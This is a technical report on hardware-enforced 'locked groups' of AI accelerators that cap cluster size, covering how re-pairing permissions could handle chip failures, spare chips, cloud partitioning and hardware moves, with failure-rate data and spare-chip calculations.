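# Authorizing changes to locked groups of AI chips after failures, cloud reallocation and moves

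## What a locked group of AI chips is and why its membership must change

A locked group is a set of AI chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs. Each chip stores a membership list, a signed list of the chip identities in its group, and blocks fast connections to any chip not on the list. Locking is meant to enforce a size limit, the largest number of accelerators that a rule, perhaps an international treaty, allows in one group. Most of the literature calls such a group a "fixed set".

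However, chips break, cloud providers reassign machines, and owners move equipment between buildings. The stored list may then no longer match the machines that should work together, and someone has to approve a new one. Re-pairing means replacing one membership list with another, and the signer is the company, authority or other body whose signature the chips accept on the new list. An approval that lets an operator repair a cluster could also let the operator expand it beyond its limit. No complete design for this process appears to have been published. Researchers have described parts of one but left the central question open.

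### Why cluster size matters

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to train them, so developers divide the work among many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs as an example of the scale at which frontier developers train.

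In data parallelism, a common way of dividing the work, each group of chips processes a different share of the training data and calculates its own adjustment to the whole model. The groups then average their adjustments, apply the result and start the next step. This exchange happens throughout the run, and a chip is idle while it waits for it. Other methods split the model itself across chips, which must then send each other intermediate results within a single step.

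Developers therefore connect accelerators directly with high-speed links, which are much faster than the ordinary data-centre network. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a rack in which these links join 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. The ordinary network between racks supplies each tray of four GPUs with 3,200 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s per GPU, a ninth as much. O'Gara and colleagues consider high-bandwidth connections essential for frontier training with current techniques, although methods that tolerate slow links are improving.

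This dependence is useful to a regulator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that computing power is a better point of intervention than data or algorithms, partly because large training runs need visible physical infrastructure and governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. Existing rules are mostly based on the total computation that goes into a model, and developers supply those figures themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them.

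A limit on cluster size applies to hardware, which inspectors can count. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, is a partial precedent. It required reports on clusters that exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the computing threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

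Size limits are also less intrusive than most alternatives. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an operator who can prove that its chips are in small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside might not have to show in detail what the chips are computing.

### The fixed-set proposal

The idea entered policy discussion through export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers those controls, asked the public for technical designs that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of advanced chips to train powerful models. Chips with a reliable limit of this kind could then be exempt from the export restrictions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the example of a product containing up to 256 accelerators,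 with their host processors and network cards. Data would move freely within the set, but communication with anything outside it would be capped at 1 GB/s. The cap had to hold in only one direction, in or out, which is enough to obstruct joint training because each set must both send its own adjustments to the model and receive everyone else's.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed the approach in January 2024 under the name "Fixed Set". In Ansari's summary, a selected number of preauthorised chips form a pod, with high bandwidth inside it and restricted bandwidth to everything outside. The same month, Onni Aarne and colleagues also discussed the proposal to hold traffic outside the pod below 1 GB/s, and traced it to the BIS request, in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

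A 1 GB/s cap on NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack would cut its outside traffic by a factor of 7,200, because the rack's ordinary network connections carry 7,200 GB/s in total. If a model has one trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, one full set of adjustments is 2,000 gigabytes. Sending that set out of the rack would take about 0.3 seconds over the ordinary network and 33 minutes under the cap. If the computation for a step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time under the cap. Compressing the adjustments, or exchanging them less often, would reduce the idle time. The 1 GB/s figure is not based on any published threshold study, and Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

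A government could impose the limit on the building instead of the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international system for pausing AI development, describes rules that require data centres to use slow cables or keep pods physically apart. These measures need no new chips, but they work only as long as inspectors can be sure that nobody has rewired the facility. Limits inside the chip, such as locked groups, would take years longer to introduce but would be more durable. Locked groups are still being discussed in Washington, where the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes sales in fixed sets among the possible conditions for export.

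### How a chip could recognise its partners

A chip that may connect only with named partners must verify that the device at the other end of a cable is one of them. Standard cryptography provides most of the tools for this.

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. In a locked group, chips use signatures to prove their identities, and the signer uses them to approve membership lists.

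The root of trust is the protected part of a chip that holds its secret key and checks signatures. Everything else depends on it, because an attacker who extracts the key can make another device pass for that chip. The H100 already has a root of trust. According to Ansari, its keys are fused onto the GPU at manufacture, and the chip verifies the signature on its firmware (the built-in control software) before starting up.

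Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its own identity, firmware or settings. It lets someone check a machine remotely, and CNAS notes that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms for this purpose in its data centres. The statement is reliable only if the key that signs it is well protected. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these technologies typically cannot withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and the owner of a locked group has that access.

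BIS sketched how the parts might fit together: each device in a set gives a signature to the others, and a tamperproof root of trust in each device holds the private keys. Adding a membership list gives a sequence that no source spells out in full:

1. Chip A sends chip B a fresh random number.
2. B signs the number with its private key and returns it.
3. A checks the signature against the public keys on its membership list.
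4. If B is on the list, A opens the high-speed link. If not, A keeps the connection below the bandwidth cap.

A check at the start does not prevent someone from switching cables afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting all the traffic that leaves a chip and controlling cluster size by restricting the supply of decryption keys. A chip outside the group could still receive the data but could not read it. The H100 has encryption circuits for its connection to the host processor, and its direct GPU-to-GPU links would probably need similar ones. Without them, chips could use occasional random identity checks instead, which would be less secure.

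### Capping the number of partners instead

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an alternative to the fixed set, an adjustable cap. Every chip has a secure cryptographic identity and checks the identities of the chips it connects to. The cap limits how many chips it can connect to but doesn't specify which ones. Only a trusted entity, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to the cap, and chips whose cap is lowered restrict or shut down their connections.

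This would make repairs much easier. When a chip fails, the operator could replace it with another certified chip without approval, because the number of chips would stay the same.

O'Gara and colleagues sometimes describe the cap as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips and sometimes as a limit on each chip's partners. The cap is weak because a chip can count its own partners but cannot easily determine the size of the whole cluster. Network cards and switches likewise have information only about the devices directly connected to them. Limiting each chip's partners does not limit the size of the cluster. If every chip may have just two partners, ten thousand chips can still form a ring, and a common method of averaging adjustments in training passes data around a ring.

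If every chip on a membership list holds the same list, no chain of high-speed connections leads out of the group, and anyone can read the group's size from the list. But every hardware change then requires a change to this signed list.

### A programmable guard on the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose a more general device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

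The guarantee processor can check claims about how the chip is used and enforce rules. One of the simplest rules Petrie and colleagues consider is a maximum cluster size, which they liken to the fixed set. They would use it as a minimum entitlement, so chips in a cluster too small to be dangerous could keep working even after an operating licence lapsed.

The rules can change after the chip has left the factory, which is the important property for re-pairing. Petrie and colleagues envisage regular firmware updates, for example every three months. They leave open who controls the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. A processor that already accepts signed updates would be a natural place to store and update a membership list. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less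 secure and to have less sophisticated rules.

### How close the technology is

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. For restrictions on networking between chips, Ansari rates external limits on cluster size, built into the facility, as near-term, meaning that they need engineering effort but no fundamental research. Ansari rates chip-level restrictions as speculative, meaning that they have no clear path to implementation.

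*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives a shorter estimate for fixed-set mechanisms, less than a year, but this assumes modified equipment and reprogrammed networks. It expects chip-level limits, the version that matters for locked groups, to need several years of research and the cooperation of manufacturers, so the two assessments are not far apart on that version. Some components are more mature. Ansari considers remote attestation near-term where it builds on existing commercial security features, though a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips still requires research.

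### What forces a change

O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, write that chips and networking equipment in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme must allow operators to swap units. They add that this may be a particular challenge for the fixed set. Their open research questions include whether there is a secure way to update which chips a pod permits, so that operators can replace broken hardware, and whether anyone can build flexible caps or lists of permitted chips without creating a weakness that a moderately resourced actor could exploit.

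O'Gara and colleagues want chips to stop working when they detect that an additional chip has been connected to their pod. A technician who replaces a dead accelerator also connects a chip that was not there before, so a repair begins the same way as a violation. The replacement is legitimate if the old chip has gone out of use and someone with authority has agreed to the swap, but the remaining chips cannot directly detect either fact. They need a re-pairing permission, which is a digitally signed instruction for named chips to accept a new membership list.

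Failure is the only cause that O'Gara and colleagues name in that question. It is the one cause nobody can schedule, but it is also the simplest to handle, because one chip replaces another and the group stays the same size.

Cloud providers may need to change locked groups when they reallocate chips among customers. A provider might rent 256 accelerators to one customer this month and divide them among four customers the next. To lock each customer's chips as a separate group, the provider has to split the original group into four, and it may have to join them again later. All the chips may be working, so the provider cannot use a fault report to justify regrouping them.

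Owners may relocate chips by moving them to another site or selling them. Moving a whole group together doesn't require changing its list unless the list is tied to a location. If only half the group moves, the chips in each half still have the other half on their lists, and any spare chips at the new site belong to no group until a signer adds them.

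## How often chips fail and how far spare chips can help

Large AI clusters have faults every day, but most don't require replacing a chip. A restart clears many of them, and technicians can fix others by repairing a cable, switch or power supply. A locked group needs re-pairing only when one of its chips is replaced. Published failure rates include all these faults, so they overstate how many re-pairing permissions a signer would have to issue. Including spare chips on the membership list from the start makes the remaining changes less urgent but doesn't remove the need for them.

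### Which faults need a new chip

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, divide hardware errors into transient and permanent ones. A transient error, such as a corrupted bit in memory or a briefly dropped connection, may never return. A permanent error requires a vendor to repair or replace degraded hardware. The symptoms can look the same at first, so it makes sense to try simple remedies before more involved ones. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on recent NVIDIA racks, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repairs that start with a software reboot, then move to a power cycle, and finally to a handoff to the vendor. A repaired machine returns to work only after a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours.

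Restarts often fix software faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that rebooting typically cured faults in the core of the operating system during a large training job at Meta. The paper also traces 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to only seven machines. Interruptions can far outnumber defective parts because one bad machine can stop a job several times before anyone identifies it.

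Cables and switches also cause some of the failures. In Reflection's racks, most faults in the high-speed links came from failed switches, not the GPUs. In the NVL72, NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, a built-in copper backplane carries the high-speed links between trays. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, found that this backplane was still not very reliable after extensive testing. Faults in the ordinary network are rarer per part. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's experience that 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, and that 0.051 per cent of those switches crash or have a critical error.

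A membership list names accelerators, so replacing a cable or a switch should normally need no permission. The one likely exception is a switch that does arithmetic on the data passing through it, for example to add up the adjustments from several chips. If the chips encrypt their traffic, such a switch must be able to decrypt it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would therefore make these switches full members of the secure system, with their own keys. A replacement switch would then need to be admitted, much like a replacement chip.

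In all other cases, only permanent damage to the accelerator itself forces a change to the list. This includes damage to its high-bandwidth memory, which technicians cannot replace separately because it sits in the same package as the processor. A memory error alone does not prove permanent damage. Kokolis and colleagues list thermal noise and cosmic rays among the likely causes of such errors, alongside defects and wear.

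### Interruptions that operators have counted

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on about 16,000 H100 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Operators had planned 47 of these stops, for purposes such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The largest causes were faulty GPUs (148 stops), GPU memory (72), software bugs (54) and network switches or cables (35). The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent, but 148 of 419 is 35 per cent, and the paper's counts add up to 419 only if 148 is correct. These figures are counts of stops, not of replaced chips.

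The study by Kokolis and colleagues covers 11 months on two research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) and one with about 8,000. The larger cluster had 6.50 job failures per 1,000 node-days and the smaller one had 2.34. A node is a server with eight GPUs, and a node-day is one server running for one day. The rate on the larger cluster was about 2.5 in some periods and as high as 17.5 in others. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in the summer of 2024. New health checks also made the rate appear to rise, because they caught faults that had previously gone unnoticed.

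Meta's newer figures come from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and classify 678 interruptions by cause. The most common cause was GPU memory, with 155, followed by devices on the connection to the host processor, with 122. Faulty GPU computation, formerly the top cause, accounted for only 50. They attribute this decline to earlier work on particular faults and the aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs.

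There is less data on rack-scale systems, and it is more recent. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 version of the NVL72. Reflection has since trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs in GB300 racks, the next version. The run lasted 21.9 days, of which 1.7 went to other uses of the cluster. It needed 103 recoveries, which are restarts of the job for any cause, and training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes. Shortly before the end, engineers relaunched the job with a batch of fixes, and the share of time spent on useful training rose from 73 to 92 per cent. Reflection does not say how many GPUs it replaced.

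The last column of the table converts the published figures to a common unit. It assumes eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

| Source | Chips | Period | What the source counts | Per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,000 H100s | 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions | 18 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 16,000 A100s | 11 months | 6.50 job failures per 1,000 node-days | 30 |
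| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 8,000 A100s | 11 months | 2.34 job failures per 1,000 node-days | 11 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 GPUs | not stated | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 10 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 GB300 GPUs | 20.2 days of training | 103 recoveries | 30 |

The rates differ by a factor of three, even between two Meta clusters with the same kind of chip. Beam's rate is at the top of the range, but it comes from a single short run and includes power, storage and software faults, so it is not enough to show that rack-scale systems are less reliable than older servers.

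Headline figures for very large clusters also measure interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. Simply scaling up the rate from Meta's 32,000-GPU job would give one every 50 minutes. These rates are alarming for anyone running a single synchronised job, because one failure can stop every chip, but a signer needs to know how many chips leave their groups permanently.

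### How many chips need replacing

No operator appears to have published how many accelerators it replaces in a year. Kokolis and colleagues come closest, reporting that technicians swapped GPUs in the larger cluster at about three times the rate in the smaller one, but they do not give either rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates between 2 and 5 per cent a month, with many cases needing vendor repair. But a vendor repair can mean a new cable or power supply rather than a new chip.

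The interruption counts allow a rough estimate of the replacement rate. If every stop that Meta attributed to a faulty GPU in the Llama 3 run had led to one new chip, the rate would have been about 6 per cent a year. Including memory faults and all other GPU categories would raise it to 11 per cent. The same calculation for the GPU categories in the 32,000-GPU job gives about 3 per cent. These estimates could be too high, because some faults probably disappeared after a restart, or too low, because technicians sometimes remove chips that never stopped a job, for instance after a failed acceptance test.

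A rate of 5 per cent a year is therefore a plausible assumption, though a secure enclosure could push the true rate higher. Under the flexHEG proposal, a chip that detects tampering may permanently disable itself, so each false alarm could mean replacing another chip. For this reason, one of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is to keep false alarms rare.

### What technicians take out

One fault can affect more than one chip. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to diagnose broken machines and give technicians repair instructions. Each machine has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace in the data centre, and an H100 machine may carry eight GPUs on one tray. When one component fails, the whole machine goes out of service. Many failures need only a reseat, which means removing a part and plugging it back in. If that does not work,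 the technician replaces the part, and for some parts the next step is to replace the board that holds it.

Several GPUs can also disappear at once because of a part they share. If two missing GPUs depend on the same chain of connections to the host processor, that chain is probably at fault, but if they depend on different chains, the fault is more likely to be in the GPUs or the board behind them (the backplane). For machines with several missing GPUs, Google's system recommended repairing the connections in 76 per cent of cases, the GPUs in 8.5 per cent and the backplane in 7 per cent. The rest were software problems. These recommendations aren't confirmed diagnoses, but they suggest that when several GPUs go missing, it is seldom because several have failed.

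Technicians also replace good parts by mistake. Wen and colleagues describe one pattern in which a faulty memory module slowed the connection to a GPU. Both symptoms triggered Google's older diagnostic rules, which called for repairs to both parts. Replacement figures from maintenance records would therefore include some good chips, and the signer could not assume that every removed chip was dead.

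On rack-scale systems, the natural unit to replace is often the four-GPU tray. NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 18 of these and nine trays of switches. Other companies arrange the same chips differently. Slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference, show a Meta version with two GPUs per tray and the 72 GPUs spread over two racks. If a technician swaps a whole NVIDIA tray to get a machine running again quickly after one GPU fails, three healthy GPUs leave the group along with the failed one. The repaired tray can later replace one in another group, but its chips must then be added to that group's list.

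### An example fleet

Suppose an operator has 72,000 chips in 1,000 locked groups of 72, and 5 per cent of the chips need replacing each year. The operator then replaces 3,600 chips a year, an average of 3.6 per group. If each replacement needs its own permission, the signer receives about ten requests a day from this operator. About 97 per cent of the groups need at least one change during the year.

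At Beam's rate, the same fleet would have about 60 interruptions a day, six times the number of replacements. The permission system would therefore have a much larger workload if it treated every interruption as a replacement.

Swapping trays would leave the number of requests roughly the same, but each permission would cover removing four chips and adding four. Over a year, up to 14,400 chips would leave their groups, and as many as 10,800 of them would still work. Requiring technicians to replace only the faulty chip would avoid this, but it would slow repairs wherever the chip is hard to separate from its board, and the operator would have to identify the faulty chip before the tray goes back into service.

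### Spares on the membership list

Operators of ordinary clusters already keep spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers kept as spares. The team swapped out whole servers whenever hardware failed. Meta reserves a few standby GPUs for its largest jobs because its internal cloud can take up to five minutes to allocate a new set of machines. Reflection assigned its main job 16 of the 18 compute trays in each rack, or 64 of 72 GPUs, and kept the other two trays as spares.

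Reflection's arrangement fits locked groups best. The spares sit in the same rack, share its switches and could be on the same membership list from the first day. When a chip fails, the operator could then use a spare at once, without a new permission. The K2 servers formed a common reserve for the whole cluster, so with locked groups, a signer would have to approve a reserve server before it could join a group.

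A group that must keep 64 of its 72 chips working has about a 1.2 per cent chance of running short in its first year, assuming that failures are independent and nobody replaces any chips. At an annual failure rate of 5 per cent, the expected number of failures, λ, is 72 × 0.05 = 3.6. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures as λ<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/k!, and the probabilities from zero to eight failures add up to 98.8 per cent. In a fleet of 1,000 groups, about 12 would run short in the first year.

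The risk grows quickly if nobody replenishes the spares:

| Time without replacements | Expected failures per group | Chance of fewer than 64 working chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 | 1% |
| 2 years | 7.2 | 30% |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 75% |
| 4 years | 14.4 | 95% |

The model slightly overstates failures because it lets a dead chip fail again. Correcting for this lowers the share of groups that exhaust their spares within four years to 92 per cent. That is still nearly all groups, so spares can only postpone re-pairing.

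The delay still helps because the operator can plan the changes. If technicians service each rack once a year and replace all its dead chips together, the signer handles 1,000 scheduled requests and about a dozen urgent ones a year, instead of 3,600 unscheduled ones. Working chips would then seldom sit idle, even if the signer took a week to answer.

The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. If 10 per cent of chips fail each year, the chance of running short in the first year rises from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. No operator has published this rate, so a regulator could reasonably ask for replacement records before deciding how many spares to allow.

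The result also assumes that a failure removes only one chip from use. Reflection's system allocates work by tray, so one failed GPU makes the other three in its tray unavailable to the main job. Two spare trays can therefore cover failures in only two trays, even if each has lost just one chip. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, each tray of four has an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one chip, and there is about a 66 per cent chance that this happens in three or more of the 18 trays. With eight spare chips, the risk of running short is 1 per cent if each failure removes one chip, but 66 per cent if it removes the whole tray. To get the full benefit of the spares, the operator needs software that can keep using the three working chips in a damaged tray.

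Spare chips in the same rack do not help when a fault takes down the whole rack. Several power events made Reflection's whole fleet unusable, and a fault in a later training run took down several racks at once. If the chips survive such a fault, the group can keep its membership list and only needs to restart once the power or the switches are working again.

Locking also raises the total cost of spares, because groups cannot share them. A shared reserve of about 3,740 chips would cover a year of failures in the example fleet with 99 per cent probability. With eight spares locked into each group, the fleet needs 8,000, and about a dozen groups still run short. Operators can use tools such as *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator for AI clusters, to work out how many spares keep a cluster reliable without wasting capacity. Locked groups would need more spares than an open cluster of the same size.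 Patel and Nishball put the full cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million, including networking and storage, so eight idle chips out of 72 tie up roughly $430,000 per rack.

Larger groups need proportionally fewer spares, because the share of chips that fail varies less when there are more chips. In a group of 256, the size that BIS gave as an example, 21 spares (8 per cent of the group) would keep the one-year risk at about 1 per cent. A group of 72 would need 11 per cent.

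### Central switches and grids

A spare is useful only if it can connect to the group in place of the failed chip, which depends on how the high-speed links are arranged. In an NVL72, every GPU connects to a central set of switches that pass data between any two GPUs. Because no GPU has to forward traffic for the others, the rest can still reach each other if one dies, and a spare anywhere in the rack can take over its work.

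Google's TPUs are connected in a grid, with each chip linked directly to its neighbours. A TPU v5p cluster has up to 8,960 chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap round to the opposite side. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, so a failed chip breaks paths that other chips use. A spare at the edge of the grid cannot simply replace a failed chip in the middle.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open a sealed enclosure after closing it, because every opening is an opportunity to tamper. But the more chips an enclosure contains, the more likely it is that one of them will need attention. They suggest including more chips than the system needs, so that it can lose a few and still function, much as solid-state drives keep spare memory. They consider this simpler for the NVL72 than for a TPU grid, where even one failed device would cause significant routing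 problems.

On the example figures, a permanent seal would be costly. With eight spares, half of the groups would drop below 64 working chips after about two years and five months. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a chip generation stays useful for frontier development until 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Keeping the risk of running short near 1 per cent over four years would require about 23 of the 72 chips to be spares, leaving a guaranteed 49. Few operators would accept that unless the failure rate proved much lower than 5 per cent a year. Sealing individual trays would be cheaper, since the operator could exchange a whole tray without opening it, but each exchange would need a re-pairing permission.

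Google handles failures in its grids partly with optical switches, which use small mirrors to steer light between fibres. In its TPU v4 clusters, fixed cables join the chips into cubes of 64, and optical switches join the cubes into a larger grid. When a chip fails, operators can disconnect its cube from the grid and connect a healthy one without moving any cables.

In a locked group, switching to a spare cube would work without a new permission only if the list already included that cube. The spares would also run out fast, because each failure puts up to 63 working chips out of use. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, a grid of 8,960 chips loses about 1.2 chips a day. Ten spare cubes, or 640 chips, would last little more than a week unless technicians repaired the damaged cubes, and each new chip they fitted would require re-pairing. Optical switching keeps the job running during repairs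 but does little to reduce the number of permissions. It does not help a group of 64 chips or fewer, which has no second cube to switch to.

Software can also keep a job running when chips fail. In the method Salpekar and colleagues describe for very large data-parallel jobs, a chip failure stops only the group of chips it belongs to, called a replica, while the other replicas continue. They estimate that this raises the share of time spent on useful training with about 100,000 GPUs from 44 to 80 per cent. Each replica contains thousands of GPUs, so the method as Meta uses it would not fit inside a locked group of 72. A smaller model could use the same principle within a locked group, and training could then continue with somewhat less computing power while the operator waits for permission to change the group.

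### Whether idle spares count towards the size limit

If a rule limits a group to 64 chips and does not count spares, an operator can list 72 chips, eight of them spares. All 72 may work for months after installation, and a basic membership list does not distinguish spares from other chips. Because all 72 can exchange data at full speed, the real group is 12.5 per cent larger than the limit. If spares count, an operator under a limit of 72 must hold back eight chips and can rely on only 64.

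Operators can reasonably complain that the second rule penalises them for preparing for failures. But they can put an idle spare to work at any time, and Reflection's spare trays ran lower-priority jobs until the main job needed them. The excess could also grow well beyond 12.5 per cent. A sealed group with 49 working chips and 23 spares would have 47 per cent more chips than its nominal size. A rule that ignored spares would encourage operators to ask for as many as possible.

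The chips could instead enforce the difference themselves by keeping a spare's high-speed links closed until the group had permanently removed another chip from its list, so that no more than 64 could ever work together. The operator could make this swap without asking anyone, and a false failure report would not enlarge the group, because the other chips would refuse to connect to the removed one. No published design includes such a rule. It would need a reliable way for all the chips to agree on which one had been removed, even if some were switched off when it happened. The operator would also still have the removed chip, which might work.

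Until someone builds and tests such a mechanism, it is safer to count every chip on the list. A regulator that wants operators to have 64 dependable chips can set the limit at 72 and assume that all 72 will sometimes run together. This loses little precision, since no one has established that 64 chips are safe and 72 are not. Inspectors can also still read a group's size from its list.

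## Cloud reallocation and moving hardware between sites

Repairs usually change one chip or one tray in a locked group, but cloud providers and owners may want to regroup dozens of working chips at once. Much of this needs no permission, because a provider can divide a locked group among customers without changing its membership list. A signer has to authorize the change when a customer needs chips from two groups, or when part of a group moves to another site.

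### How providers divide accelerators among customers

An older system from the British chipmaker Graphcore organizes hardware at three levels. *Clusters*, part of the manual for Graphcore's management software, describes how an administrator first joins machines into a cluster, with each machine belonging to only one cluster. The administrator then sets aside some of those machines as an allocation. A customer who wants to run a program requests a partition, which is a set of chips from that allocation. The cluster is the closest equivalent to a locked group. Partitions can be created and removed within it, but an allocation cannot include machines from more than one cluster.

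On NVIDIA's current racks, the process has roughly five steps:

1. The provider installs a physical group of GPUs with high-speed links between them. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, this can be one 72-GPU rack or two 36-GPU racks cabled together. Separate racks otherwise communicate over InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network, as NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains.
2. A customer reserves capacity. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out GB200 systems as "UltraServers" of 36 or 72 GPUs. AWS's *Use P6e-GB200 UltraServers with Amazon EKS* notes that the four-GPU machines inside them are not available separately.
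3. If several customers share a physical group, an administrator divides it into partitions. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives the example of putting half of a rack's compute trays in one partition and half in another. GPUs in different partitions cannot reach each other over the high-speed links.
4. A scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines, places each job. NVIDIA advises keeping its assignments in line with the rack boundaries. In a service that AWS (2026) announced in June, the scheduler receives a map of these boundaries automatically.
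5. When a customer leaves or needs a different number of chips, the administrator deletes the partition or adds and removes GPUs. NVIDIA provides software commands for this, so nobody has to touch a cable.

In a newer version of NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, the site operator handles the initial setup and customers manage their own partitions.

Suppose one customer rents all 72 chips of a locked group in March, and three customers rent 24 each in April. The provider partitions the group in April so that the customers can't reach each other's chips. Every chip keeps the same membership list, and the partitions only restrict connections that the list already permits. When those customers leave, the provider can merge the partitions again, and the group never exceeds 72 chips. The signer doesn't need to know about these changes. If the provider locked each customer's chips as a separate group,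 it would need a permission for every merger and probably for every split, without making the size limit any safer.

A partition is much like a membership list that the provider can change at will. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation*, an administrator can define one by listing either the GPUs' identifiers or their physical positions, such as the rack and slot. Listing positions should make repairs easier, because a replacement GPU in the same slot could replace the old one in the partition. But it would be a poor basis for a locked group, because a chip can prove its identity with a signature but has no comparable way to prove which slot it is in.

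### When a customer needs 96 chips

Suppose the provider has locked its chips in groups of 72 and a customer needs 96 for one job. The provider could split the job between two groups, lock larger groups in advance, or ask for permission to re-pair chips when the customer arrives.

If the size limit is 72 chips, only the first option is allowed, because a locked group of 96 would exceed the limit even with a valid signature. The other two options make sense only if the limit is at least 96 and the provider has chosen smaller groups.

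NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks have no high-speed links between them, so a larger membership list would not create any. But under the BIS version of the rule, which caps all traffic out of a group at 1 GB/s, it would let two racks in the same locked group use the ordinary network between them at full speed. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists that network's total bandwidth as 28.8 terabits per second for 72 GPUs, or 50 GB/s per GPU. This is an eighteenth of the speed of the links inside the rack, but 48 GPUs together could still send 2,400 GB/s.

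#### Splitting the job

Splitting a customer's chips between locked groups has little effect on performance if the customer is running a finished model. If each copy of the model needs eight chips, the provider can put nine copies in one group and three in another. The copies answer separate requests and exchange little data.

Training is much harder to split. The customer might be training a model with 70 billion parameters, where the adjustment to each parameter takes two bytes and each step takes ten seconds on 96 chips with fast connections. If the provider puts 48 chips in each of two groups, the two halves must exchange 140 gigabytes in each direction after every step. That takes 140 seconds under the cap, so the chips would be idle 93 per cent of the time. In a single locked group, the same exchange would take about 0.06 seconds.

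The customer would do better to rent one group of 72, even though each step would take a third longer. Splitting becomes competitive only if the two halves exchange their adjustments less often than once every 42 steps. With an exchange every 100 steps, the 96 chips would do as much computation as about 84 well-connected ones, although each step might improve the model less.

A customer cannot fall back on a single 72-chip group if its model does not fit in that group's memory. AWS lists 13.4 terabytes of memory for a 72-GPU GB200 system, so 96 of those chips would have about 17.9 terabytes. The newer GB300 version has 1.5 times as much memory, or about 20 terabytes across 72 chips. Some customers who need the memory of 96 GB200 chips could therefore move to a GB300 rack instead of a larger group.

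#### Locking larger groups in advance

Larger groups need no approvals after the first one, but some chips may be left over. The table shows how many customers of this kind fit in groups of different sizes, not counting spares.

| Chips in each locked group | Customers needing 96 chips | Chips left over | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 144 | 1 | 48 | 33% |
| 256 | 2 | 64 | 25% |
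| 288 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

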